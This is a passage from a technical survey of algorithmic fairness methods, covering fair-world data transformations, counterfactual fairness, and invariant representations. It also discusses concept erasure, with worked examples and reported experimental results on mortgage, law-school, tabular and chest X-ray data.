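Leininger and colleagues then used real data on 83,808 mortgage applications from Black and non-Hispanic White people in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 48.6% of Black applicants and 67.9% of White applicants. A model trained on the original records scored 0.809 for demographic parity. Models trained and tested on records transformed with *fairadapt* scored 0.989, and those trained and tested on records transformed with Bothmann and colleagues' method scored 0.994.

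The results table lists the fair world only as "unknown" because nobody has records of how lenders would have treated these applicants if race had never affected their finances or the decisions. Following the applicants for longer wouldn't supply such records, because it would show only what happens to them in the real world.

Leininger and colleagues therefore checked the transformation indirectly. They trained models on the original mortgage records with an increasingly strong demographic parity penalty and tested them on the transformed records. Ranking accuracy rose as the gap between the groups shrank. The same had happened in the simulated fair world, so they concluded that the transformation had worked.

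The check is weak evidence for that conclusion. It shows that demographic parity goes together with accuracy on the transformed records, as it should in any world where the groups' outcomes are equal. In the work-test example, the groups have equal averages whether the reference is A, B or the midpoint, so the check could not show which of these worlds is right. A method that gave group B extra approvals at random until the rates matched might also pass.

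The mortgage test also treats the whole gap as unjust. Its graph contains only race, age, gender, loan amount, loan purpose, debt ratio and the lender's decision. Leininger and colleagues warn that a wrong graph can leave some effects of race in the data.

### Aiming at an ideal in an unjust world

Even a well-defined fair world may be a poor guide to action. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) draws on a debate in political philosophy. In *ideal theory*, philosophers describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by its distance from that ideal. In *non-ideal theory*, they start from actual injustices and ask what causes them and who should correct them. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most research on fair machine learning is ideal theory on a small scale, because researchers choose a kind of equality that a fair world would have, measure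 the distance from it, and adjust an algorithm to reduce that distance.

This approach can overlook some wrongs entirely. A judge who denies everyone parole, regardless of the facts, satisfies every rule about equal treatment of groups. Moving closer to the ideal can also make things worse. A perfectly just society might ignore race, but ending race-conscious policies today would also end programmes that remedy past discrimination. Because ideal theory often assumes that nearly everyone does what justice requires, it gives little guidance to a decision-maker when others do not.

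Defining the fair world by causes partly avoids this objection, since anyone who draws the graph has to ask how the gap arose. But the transformation changes only the data. A lender that raises an applicant's recorded savings to their fair-world level doesn't change the applicant's actual savings. If the applicant then defaults, the loan may have done harm, a risk that Yeom and Tschantz also mention.

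Similarly, a new employee whose test score the firm raised from 65 to 75 may still lack skills that the firm never taught group B. Under non-ideal theory, the firm would focus on its training policy, which it can change. A lender can't end residential segregation by itself, so its responsibilities may differ.

Fazelpour and Lipton still find ideals useful as hypotheses about how to solve a particular problem. On this view, the firm could hire on transformed scores, see whether the new employees from group B succeed, and revise its training or its definition of the fair world if they do not.

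People who agreed on the ideal would also have to decide how to judge the mistakes that any real system makes. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that algorithmic fairness concerns how departures from the ideal are distributed. For example, two models might each misjudge 10% of people by fair-world standards, but one might err equally often in both groups and the other only in group B.

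### The charge of modelling a false world

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, also criticise the idea of a fair world. They argue that if groups differ in the population on which a model will be used, a representative sample will show the difference and an accurate model will reproduce it. Researchers would then have to alter the data or the training to "reflect a false world" in order to equalise the groups. They also object that researchers use "bias" for both measurement error and any departure from equality between groups, which makes a moral judgement look like a statistical finding.

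They criticise Friedler and colleagues in particular for relying on qualities that nobody can observe. The claim that measurement distorts such a quality rests on assumptions about that quality. Besides, a lender may want to predict defaults rather than creditworthiness in some deeper sense.

Sometimes, however, there is good evidence about the underlying quality. In the hospital study described earlier, diagnoses and test results showed that cost was a biased measure of health need. Poe and El Mestari accept that more accurate measurements are the right response to distorted ones, so they and their opponents largely agree about such cases.

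A fair world is harder to define when the records are accurate but the outcomes themselves result from injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) considers the objection that nobody can know what would happen in a world without structural injustice, and replies that reasonable confidence is enough. Eyewitnesses would still notice suspects running from a crime, because perception and memory don't depend on segregation. It is much less likely that ZIP codes would still predict creditworthiness. Such comparisons can show which relationships would be weaker in a fair world, but not by how much, so the firm still wouldn't know whether to change a score of 65 to 71 or 75.

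Defenders of the fair world can also accept that it does not describe the real world, since Bothmann and colleagues themselves call it fictitious. They claim that some decisions should depend on how people would have fared without the effects of the sensitive attribute. Poe and El Mestari say they neither support nor oppose any particular conception of fairness. They want researchers to state openly how much accuracy their methods give up, and they suggest that the law may need to treat these methods as a form of affirmative action.

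The mortgage results show why researchers should state which data they used to measure accuracy. Ranking accuracy was 0.716 on the original records and 0.713 after Bothmann and colleagues' method, but the second figure measures how well a model predicts the transformed approvals. To find out how much accuracy the method loses in today's world, a lender would also have to test the model against untransformed outcomes.

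## Asking what a person's data would be if their group were different

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a prediction counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The fair world, by contrast, leaves everyone in their own group.

The definition needs a *causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each feature arises from the group, from other features and from unobserved background factors such as skill. Write $G$ for the group, $X$ for the other features, $U$ for the background factors and $\hat Y$ for the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

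$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g}(U)=y \mid X=x,\,G=g)=P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}(U)=y \mid X=x,\,G=g)$$

for every person, every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $g'$. The arrow means setting the group to a value and letting the equations recompute everything that the group affects. Both sides use the person's actual details, $x$ and $g$, as evidence about $U$. The person's features can therefore change in the comparison, but $U$ and the equations stay the same.

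### One applicant in three steps

Scores on the firm's work test average 70 in group A and 60 in group B. Suppose that the causal model is

$$\text{score}=70+U \text{ in group A},\qquad \text{score}=60+U \text{ in group B}$$

where $U$ is skill, which follows the same bell curve around zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Take an applicant in group B who scores 65:

1. Infer the background. The applicant's skill is $65-60=5$.
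2. Change the group from B to A and leave $U$ at 5.
3. Recompute the features. The score becomes $70+5=75$.

A counterfactually fair model must make the same prediction for a score of 65 in group B as for a score of 75 in group A. (In this simple case, the rank-preserving transformation with A as the reference also gives 75.)

Deleting the group column would not achieve this. Suppose that later performance, measured in the same points, equals $U$, and that the groups are the same size. A linear regression on the score alone predicts 0.8 points more performance for each extra point, so its prediction for the applicant is 8 points lower as a member of B than as a member of A. A regression that also uses the group adds 10 points to scores from group B, so its prediction is the same in either case. Kusner and colleagues prove this result for linear models of this form, but it no longer holds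 if the group also affects the performance being predicted.

A more general way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from things the group doesn't affect. Often no observed feature qualifies, so the model must use estimates of $U$. Kusner and colleagues tried this on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test. The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model that also used race and sex and 0.894 for one that left them out. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.929 and 0.918.

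The ordinary models' predictions changed when the researchers changed students' race, but hardly at all when they changed only students' sex. The researchers computed these changes with a causal model in which a single hidden factor, knowledge, affects all the grades. The test could not show whether the causal model was right.

### Encoders built from counterfactuals

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, turn the three steps into an encoder. It infers a person's $U$, computes the features the person would have in every other group, and combines the actual and computed features with a *symmetric function*. A symmetric function, such as the average, gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs. The representation consists of the combined features and $U$.

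For the applicant, the average of 65 and 75 is 70, so the representation is (70, 5). Someone in group A with a score of 75 also has a skill of 5 and a counterfactual score of 65, so they receive the same representation and no classifier can treat the two differently. Zuo and colleagues prove that any predictor trained on such representations is exactly counterfactually fair. The average adds no information, because both scores follow from $U$ and the causal model, but it may make the information easier for a classifier to use.

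The guarantee requires the right causal model. Zuo and colleagues assume the graph and equations are known, except for numbers that the user can estimate from data. When subtraction can't recover $U$, they suggest estimating it with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into random hidden variables and reconstruct the record from them.

Experts may find it easier to agree on a rougher graph. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) requires only the causal links between broad concepts, such as intelligence affecting career. The encoder learns one number per concept and keeps these numbers separate from its representation of the sensitive attribute. The proof of counterfactual fairness assumes that this separation is perfect, that no other feature causes the sensitive attribute,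 and that the label causes none of the features.

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does not rely on a causal graph supplied in advance, because a wrong graph can make predictions unfair. In the paper's example, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. If a graph mistakenly shows the car affecting salary, the car seems unrelated to race. A method that relies on this graph will use the car to make predictions, which brings the effects of race back in.

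Their method trains a network to generate counterfactual versions of each record from the observed data. It then penalises differences between the predictions for the real and generated versions, and discourages the use of features whose link to the label varies between groups. This still requires two causal assumptions:

- No other variable causes the sensitive attribute.
- Features that directly cause the label have the same relationship to it in every group, while the relationship may vary for other features.

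Ma and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model.

### Two causal models for the same scores

The applicant's counterfactual score was 75 because the model assumed that $U$ raises scores in both groups. Suppose instead that managers mark the test and that $U$ is assertiveness, which they reward in group A and punish in group B. The equation for group A is unchanged, but the score in group B is now $60-U$. Since $U$ follows a bell curve around zero, the scores in each group have the same distribution as before. The counterfactuals are different:

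| Actual score in group B | Score in A if $U$ helps both groups | Score in A if $U$ helps A and hurts B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 65 | 75 |
| 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 65 | 75 | 65 |

More scores would not show which column is right, and neither would an experiment that could assign people to groups at random but observed each person in only one group. Kusner and colleagues accept that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures. The two assumptions of Ma and colleagues don't determine which column is right either, since both assumptions can hold in each model if test scores affect the label in the same way in both groups.

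The example also shows that marginal invariance doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose an encoder records only how far each person's score is from their group's average, and this number has the same distribution in both groups. Even the best adversary then scores 0. But if managers punish assertiveness in group B, the applicant who scored 65 is 5 points above average in B and would be 5 points below average in A. A classifier using this number could satisfy demographic parity and still make a different decision about this applicant if they were in group A.

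### Hidden common causes

The causal model can also be wrong about why two features are correlated. This matters especially if the firm considers some effects of group membership acceptable. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues offer a *path-dependent* version of their definition, which keeps the features on acceptable causal paths at their actual values and recomputes the others. Zuo and colleagues' encoder has a corresponding version.

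Suppose that people in group B attend two fewer evening courses on average, and that within each group, each course attended is associated with 2 extra points on the test. If the courses cause the extra points, attendance accounts for 4 points of the 10-point gap, and a firm that accepts this effect would raise the applicant's score from 65 to 71. The same records could also arise if the courses teach nothing and motivated people both attend more courses and score higher. In that case, attendance accounts for none of the gap, and the score should become 75.

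Motivation would be an *unmeasured confounder*, a hidden cause of two features. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) estimate how much unfairness one could cause. They build a counterfactually fair predictor on the assumption that the unexplained parts of the features are independent. Then they suppose that these parts are correlated, refit the causal model, and use it to generate each person's counterfactual record. They measure unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction. They can't determine the true correlation from the data, so they try a range of values and leave experts to judge which are plausible.

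In the law school data, unfairness jumped with even a slight correlation, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small misspecification of the model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last rise. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones did. The researchers found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction, with race as the sensitive attribute.

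These tests treated no path as acceptable. Under that rule, a hidden confounder would make no difference in the evening-course example, because the whole 10-point gap must be removed and the score becomes 75 either way. A hidden confounder can matter when the relationships between features are curved, as Kilbertus and colleagues allowed.

In both datasets, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of ordinary models with and without race. However, the researchers measured unfairness differently for the ordinary models, using the average squared distance between each model's predictions and those of the fair predictor on the actual records. They did not measure how much an ordinary model's predictions would change if people's race changed, so the comparison doesn't establish that a wrong causal model is better than none.

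### The objection from social categories

All these methods treat the group as a value that one can change while the rest of the causal model stays the same. Critics doubt that this makes sense for race and gender. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) defend counterfactual fairness but illustrate the difficulty with Bob, an imaginary Black defendant. They ask whether, if Bob were White, only his parents would be White or his grandparents too, and whether he would have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood, but they don't try to answer.

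Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that the main theories of race fit the counterfactual method badly. Some philosophers deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power relations created races, so a person's race couldn't be changed while society stayed the same. The method seems to require treating race as a physical trait, a view Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. They also object that people with different standpoints may disagree about which imaginary world is most similar to ours.

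They describe the counterfactual as keeping everything about a person the same except race. Kusner and colleagues' definition differs slightly, because it lets race change other features. But the objection still applies to what that definition holds fixed, which is the person's background $U$ and the equations that describe society.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticize *modularity*, the assumption that one can change one causal link in a model without altering the others. They compare sex with religion. Going to Mass is part of what being Catholic means, not an effect of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, the category itself would change, and so might its effects on how people are treated.

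Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal graph treats the choice of department as an effect of sex. They reply that the association between mathematics and men is part of what sex means in our society. A world in which men and women applied equally often to study mathematics would therefore have a different category of sex, and wouldn't tell us whether Berkeley discriminated in this one.

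They support this view by comparing sex with attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but it would not be wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider social significance. If sex discrimination is wrong in this way because of social relations, a model that separates sex from those relations leaves out the source of the wrong.

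The objection is stronger for some features than others. Unequal access to certain careers is plausibly part of what gender is, but a score on one firm's work test is a much less plausible part. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't offer a procedure for deciding which features help make up a category.

### Replies to the objection

Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for several more specific changes. Experimenters can make some of these changes. For instance, they can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a job application. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

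Changing only the perceived group makes the question clearer and sometimes testable. The firm could run an audit study of how its test is marked. If papers that received high marks under group A names received low marks under group B names, the last column of the table of scores would be more plausible. But changing the name on a paper doesn't account for the training that group B never received, so this approach covers less unfairness than the original definition.

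Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the reply because people have no agreed perception of race. Changing a name may also change more than perceived race. An employer might infer from a name where an applicant lives. Leavitt (2026) reports in *Which Effect of Race?* that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann now argue that such associations are part of what makes a name a racial cue.

Another reply restricts the question to particular causal paths. In the Berkeley case, Kusner and colleagues suggest that a department choice under the applicant's control is acceptable, and that only a remaining effect of sex on admission would be unfair. This avoids asking which department a woman would have chosen if she had been a man. But it still separates sex from the choice of department, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that separation.

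Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but argue that it can still be a cause, just as the colour red can. If a bird pecks at anything red, red causes the pecking, even though nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its exact shade, such as crimson. Similarly, race can cause worse treatment through the more specific attributes that make it up. Researchers have to state which attributes those are, and different choices can lead to different verdicts about discrimination.

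Leavitt argues that a study of the effect of race need not hold everything else equal. It could compare a prosecutor's response to a Black and a White arrestee with the same neighbourhood and criminal record, or let those details differ as they typically do between the groups. In data from a campaign experiment, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters did not favour Hispanic candidates when other traits were equal, but did when those traits varied with ethnicity. Both effects are well defined, and researchers must choose the one that fits their question.

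This is more useful for studying discrimination than for counterfactual fairness. Leavitt compares one decision-maker's responses to two different people, which doesn't require knowing what one person's record would be in another group.

### When counterfactual fairness matches a group measure

If the firm does accept a causal model, it may be able to check counterfactual fairness without computing anybody's counterfactual. Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies one of the usual group measures. Which measure it is depends on how the bias arose:

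| Source of bias | Equivalent measure | Is the best counterfactually fair predictor also the most accurate one in the unbiased population? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: the group affects the recorded label but not the true one | Demographic parity | No general guarantee |
| Selection on label: the group and the label affect who is in the data | Equalized odds | Yes, if the label is equally common overall in both populations |
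| Selection on predictors: the group and the features affect who is in the data | Calibration by group | Yes |

The proofs assume that nothing else in the model causes group membership and that no causal effects cancel out exactly. They also assume that the link between group and label is *purely spurious*, meaning that among people in the same group, only features that the group doesn't affect help to predict the label.

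The first two rows agree with what Blum and Stangl's model implies for wrong labels and for people missing because of their labels.

Anthis and Veitch also give a simple way to build a counterfactually fair predictor under these assumptions. Their method trains an ordinary model that uses the group, predicts for each person once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and averages the two predictions, weighted by the groups' shares of the target population. In the firm's files, 75% of certificate holders in A and 45% in B have good ratings, so with equal groups the average is 60%. For people without a certificate, the average is 20%. The firm would select certificate holders in both groups, which is the best policy in World 2, where managers marked down 40% of group B's good performers.

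The method can fail when the ratings are more biased. If managers had marked down 70% of group B's good performers, the average for certificate holders would be 49% and the firm would select nobody. Selecting nobody is counterfactually fair and satisfies demographic parity, but it is wrong about half of all employees, so the first row of the table offers no guarantee of accuracy.

Anthis and Veitch tested the method on the Adult income data with an invented group that affected only the recorded race. They introduced each kind of bias into the training data and measured accuracy on the unbiased data:

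| Bias in the training data | Ordinary model with group | Ordinary model without group | Counterfactually fair model | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With measurement error, the fair model was 5.9 points less accurate on the biased data than the ordinary model with group, but 1.7 points more accurate on the unbiased data. For each kind of bias, the gap on the matching fairness measure was below half a percentage point, while the gaps on the other two measures ranged from 8 to 82 points. These results confirm the theory in a setting the researchers built to satisfy most of its assumptions.

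Real discrimination often violates the assumption of a purely spurious link. If people in group B perform worse because the firm refused to train them, group membership affects their true performance as well as their ratings. The equivalences in the table then no longer hold, and a predictor that satisfies demographic parity may not be counterfactually fair.

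## What removing group information does when the population stays the same

Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that the firm may be unable to defend. An auditor can test for marginal and class-conditional invariance in recorded data without such a model. The effects of these two kinds of invariance are easiest to work out when the predictive model is used on people who resemble those in its training data.

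### From the representation to the predictions

A classifier receives only the representation $z$, so the share of group $g$ that it accepts is

$$P(\hat y=1 \mid g)=\sum_z P(\hat y=1 \mid z)\,P(z \mid g)$$

The first factor is the same for both groups, because the classifier doesn't take the group as an input. Under marginal invariance the second factor is also the same, so the classifier accepts equal shares of both groups, which is demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, the same argument applies separately to people with positive labels and people with negative labels. The groups then have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which is equalized odds.

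In the firm's files, half of each group holds the professional certificate. A representation that records only the certificate is therefore marginally invariant, and a rule that selects certificate holders accepts 50% of each group. But, as shown earlier, this rule fails equalized odds on the files because its false positive rate is 25% in A and 39% in B.

No useful classifier could satisfy both criteria on these files. If the true positive rate $t$ and the false positive rate $f$ are the same in both groups, the acceptance rates differ by

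$$(\pi_A-\pi_B)(t-f)$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the groups' prevalences. For the model with rates of 80% and 20%, this gives $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, the 12-point gap calculated at the start. The gap disappears only if the prevalences are equal or if $t=f$, in which case people with good ratings are no more likely to be accepted than anyone else.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, point out that a classifier can have equal acceptance rates or equal error rates at its chosen cutoff even if its representation reveals the group. Invariance is stricter because it must hold for every classifier and cutoff a vendor might choose.

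### A minimum error under demographic parity

Take 100 people from each group and a model that predicts "good" for the same number, $k$, in both. In group A 50 people have good ratings, so at least $|50-k|$ predictions are wrong. In group B at least $|30-k|$ are wrong. Whatever $k$ is, these two numbers add up to at least 20. In general, if $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the groups' error rates, demographic parity implies

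$$e_A+e_B \ge |\pi_A-\pi_B|$$

This is the limit on average accuracy that Yeom and Tschantz proved, written in terms of errors. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) shows that it holds for every encoder and every classifier. At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the prevalence gap, or 10% in the example.

The formula doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so the overall error rate can be low even when one group's is high. If group B were 5% of the workforce, a model could be right about everyone in A, wrong about 20% of B, and wrong about only 1% of employees overall. Accepting some disparity lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates. If the firm tolerates a parity gap of 5 points, that minimum falls from 20% to 15%.

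Whether these errors are real depends on whether the ratings are accurate. In World 1 they are, so a model that satisfies demographic parity does misjudge people. In World 2, a model that knew everybody's true performance would predict "good" for half of each group and make no mistakes. Measured against the recorded ratings, it would still make 20 errors per 100 people in group B, all on good performers whom managers had marked down. If the true share of good performers in B were 40%, half of the minimum error would be real mistakes and half would come from the wrong ratings.

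Zhao and Gordon also show that when nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups, a fair representation brings the groups' error rates closer together. In World 2, selecting certificate holders is best for both groups and gives each an error rate of 25%. In World 1, the best rule for B is to select nobody, and selecting certificate holders gives an error rate of 25% for A and 35% for B.

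### Why removal cannot both matter and cost nothing

A more general limit applies even when prevalence is equal across groups. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* divides the input into task features, which the condition of interest causes, and group features, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a task feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is a group feature. The paper calls a dataset unbiased if the group features don't help to predict the label once the task features are known. By this definition, a difference in prevalence between groups can make a dataset biased even if every label is correct and nobody acted unfairly.

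Their "futility" proposition then follows in four steps:

1. A marginally invariant representation cannot use the group features, because they reveal the group.
2. Ordinary training with enough data keeps what helps to predict the label and ignores the rest. On unbiased data it ignores the group features anyway, so removal changes something only if the training data are biased.
3. Removal costs nothing only if the representation keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label in the test data. Since the representation has given up the group features, they must add nothing there, so the test data must be unbiased.
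4. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, they are either both biased or both unbiased. Removal therefore cannot both change something and cost nothing.

The third step rests on an identity from information theory:

$$I(y;\,x_{\text{task}},x_{\text{group}})=I(y;\,x_{\text{task}})+I(y;\,x_{\text{group}}\mid x_{\text{task}})$$

Here $I$ measures how much information the features give about the label $y$. A representation built from the task features can contain at most the information in the first term on the right, so it loses no information about $y$ only if the second term is zero.

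Suppose the firm's files also include home addresses that reveal the group. The addresses then help to predict ratings even among certificate holders, so the files are biased in the proposition's sense. Removing the addresses has the same effect as dropping the group did earlier. It increases errors in group B when the firm tests on similar files but, in World 2, halves the number of true errors. The firm would see that improvement only in test data with correct ratings, which would have a different distribution from the files.

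The second step does not cover the case where the lesion determines the diagnosis and the disease is more common in one group. The dataset then counts as unbiased, but the lesion alone gives some information about the group. The conclusion still holds, because if a representation without group information kept everything relevant to the label, encoding the group would not have improved predictions in ordinary training.

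The assumption about ordinary training is easier to doubt. The researchers accept that a model with too little data may use group features that don't help, and that removing them could improve accuracy even on the same population, but they question whether this matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

### Tests on unaltered medical images

The same researchers compared ordinary training with an adversarial encoder on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. Some collections record more than one sensitive attribute, which gave 11 combinations to test. For each one, they split the unaltered data at random into training and test sets and trained each method from five random starts. (They also added bias to the training data on purpose, which makes the test a case of distribution shift.)

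In all 11 combinations, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it, in both groups. A class-conditional method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell most where subgroup separability was lowest. The researchers suggest that features revealing the group are harder to separate from features showing the disease in those cases, so removing the group features also damages the disease features.

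These results are consistent with the proposition but don't isolate the cause of the losses. The researchers treated the unaltered datasets as unbiased, and under the proposition, group information can be removed from unbiased data without loss. The losses must therefore come from bias already in the data or from adversarial training damaging useful features.

### Tests with larger prevalence gaps

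Parikh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study of altered face outlines, compared the two kinds of invariance directly. They used five tabular datasets and a large collection of chest X-rays with two diagnoses, fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). To widen the prevalence gap, they removed some of the lower-prevalence group's positive cases from both the training and test data.

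The 1,800 tabular runs compared ordinary training with *fair normalizing flows*, which estimate how each group's records are distributed and recode them so that the distributions match. The runs varied the prevalence gap, the strength of the penalty, the input features and the random start. Another 60 runs on X-rays also tested an adversary and a maximum mean discrepancy penalty.

After training, the researchers tried to predict the group from the representation with five *probes*: a logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. They reported the best probe's AUROC, which measures ranking accuracy and is 0.5 for random guessing. The next table gives the AUROC for predicting the label and the equalized odds gap in percentage points, with half of the lower-prevalence group's positives removed.

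| Dataset and attribute | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: marginal | AUROC: class-conditional | Gap: ordinary | Gap: marginal | Gap: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census (occupation), sex | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Crime, racial composition | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan credit (default), sex | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
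| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays, edema, sex | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly, sex | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data, where the label is whether a person has a high-level occupation. After the removals, 20% of women and 62% of men had a positive label. Marginal invariance cut the demographic parity gap from 30 points to 1, but it raised the equalized odds gap from 5 points to 31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Because the model gave both sexes the same scores despite this difference in prevalence, it overestimated women's chances by 22 points on average and underestimated men's by the same amount. Class-conditional invariance kept AUROC at 0.89 but only reduced the parity gap to 27 points.

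The marginally invariant representation also still contained information about sex. The best probe's overall AUROC for sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing, but among people with the same label it was 0.79, slightly higher than after ordinary training.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the label and the attribute are associated, a representation that is independent of the attribute either contains no information about the label or reveals something about the attribute among people with the same label.

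They demonstrate this with 19,237 chest X-rays. The label is a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. They removed tube information with LEACE, a method that changes a representation as little as possible while giving both groups the same average. An attacker who saw only the altered representation was worse at identifying tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the representation would have passed an ordinary audit. Yet tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing group differences within each diagnosis instead recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE.

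However, marginal invariance can also narrow the equalized odds gap, which grew in four rows of Parikh and colleagues' table and shrank in three. In the firm's files, for example, a classifier that uses the group accepts 75% of well-rated people in A and none in B. One that uses only the certificate accepts 75% in both and leaves a gap of 14 points in false positive rates. Marginal invariance doesn't guarantee anything about error rates, but ordinary training can leave larger gaps between groups.

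The results for class-conditional invariance also need some caution. Its gap grew on the crime data, where part of one group had fewer than 80 records. A seed-by-seed table in the paper's appendix, apparently from a different configuration, shows weaker results, with gaps of 6 to 7 points on the Dutch data and 41 to 48 on Adult.

The gap also depends on the cutoff. On Adult, the marginally invariant model's gap was 40 points at the cutoff chosen on validation data but 6 points at 0.5, where the model predicted few positives for anyone. On Dutch, the gap changed less, from 31 points at the validation cutoff to 22 at 0.5.

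A lender or employer that needs only one score can avoid some of the loss in predictive performance. When Parikh and colleagues equalised the distributions of the final scores rather than the whole representation on the Dutch data, AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71, and the parity gap was still below 1 point. The equalized odds gap remained large, at 26 points. This approach also does nothing to make other classifiers fairer, which was the original purpose of fair representations.

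### Why group information is hard to erase

None of these methods removed group information completely. Even with the strongest settings, the best probe reached 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays, so the results in the table are for representations that are only approximately invariant.

Cerrato and colleagues had met the same problem in the tests described at the start, which involved about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated attempts to recover the group. They also prove that if every layer of a network gives different inputs different outputs, as layers with smooth S-shaped activations can, then

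$$I(z;\,g)=I(x;\,g)$$

The representation $z$ contains exactly as much information about the group $g$ as the input $x$ does, even if $z$ has fewer dimensions. This does not apply with activations that map many inputs to zero, or with the randomness or rounding mentioned earlier.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, show that nonlinear models could still recover the attribute after earlier methods, including adversarial ones, were used to remove it. Their method, Obliviator, works gradually, repeating two steps. It trains an encoder to reduce a general measure of dependence on the attribute, then rearranges the encoder's output so that useful information is easier to preserve.

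Parikh and colleagues tried Obliviator and many other methods on the edema task, using X-rays with their natural prevalence. They tested 51 configurations, each from a single random start. A selection shows how the ability to diagnose edema changed as sex became harder to detect:

| Method | AUROC for edema | Best probe's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| LEACE | 0.84 | 0.96 |
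| LEACE on random nonlinear features | 0.82–0.84 | 0.83–0.91 |
| The 2013 prototype method | 0.83–0.84 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | 0.80–0.82 | 0.51–0.65 |
| Obliviator | 0.75–0.76 | 0.50–0.51 |
| The same output for everybody | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LEACE guards only against linear classifiers. With random nonlinear features, linear probes performed close to chance, but nonlinear probes still detected sex easily. Obliviator hid sex almost perfectly but lowered AUROC for edema by 8 or 9 points.

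Newer methods may reduce this loss of accuracy. Akbari and colleagues found that their method preserved more useful information when it started from the representations of more capable language models. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, a text benchmark, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports about 69% accuracy in predicting sentiment with a parity gap of 3 points, compared with 60% to 67% for Obliviator. No method can eliminate the loss when the label and the group are associated, because the minimum error applies to all methods.

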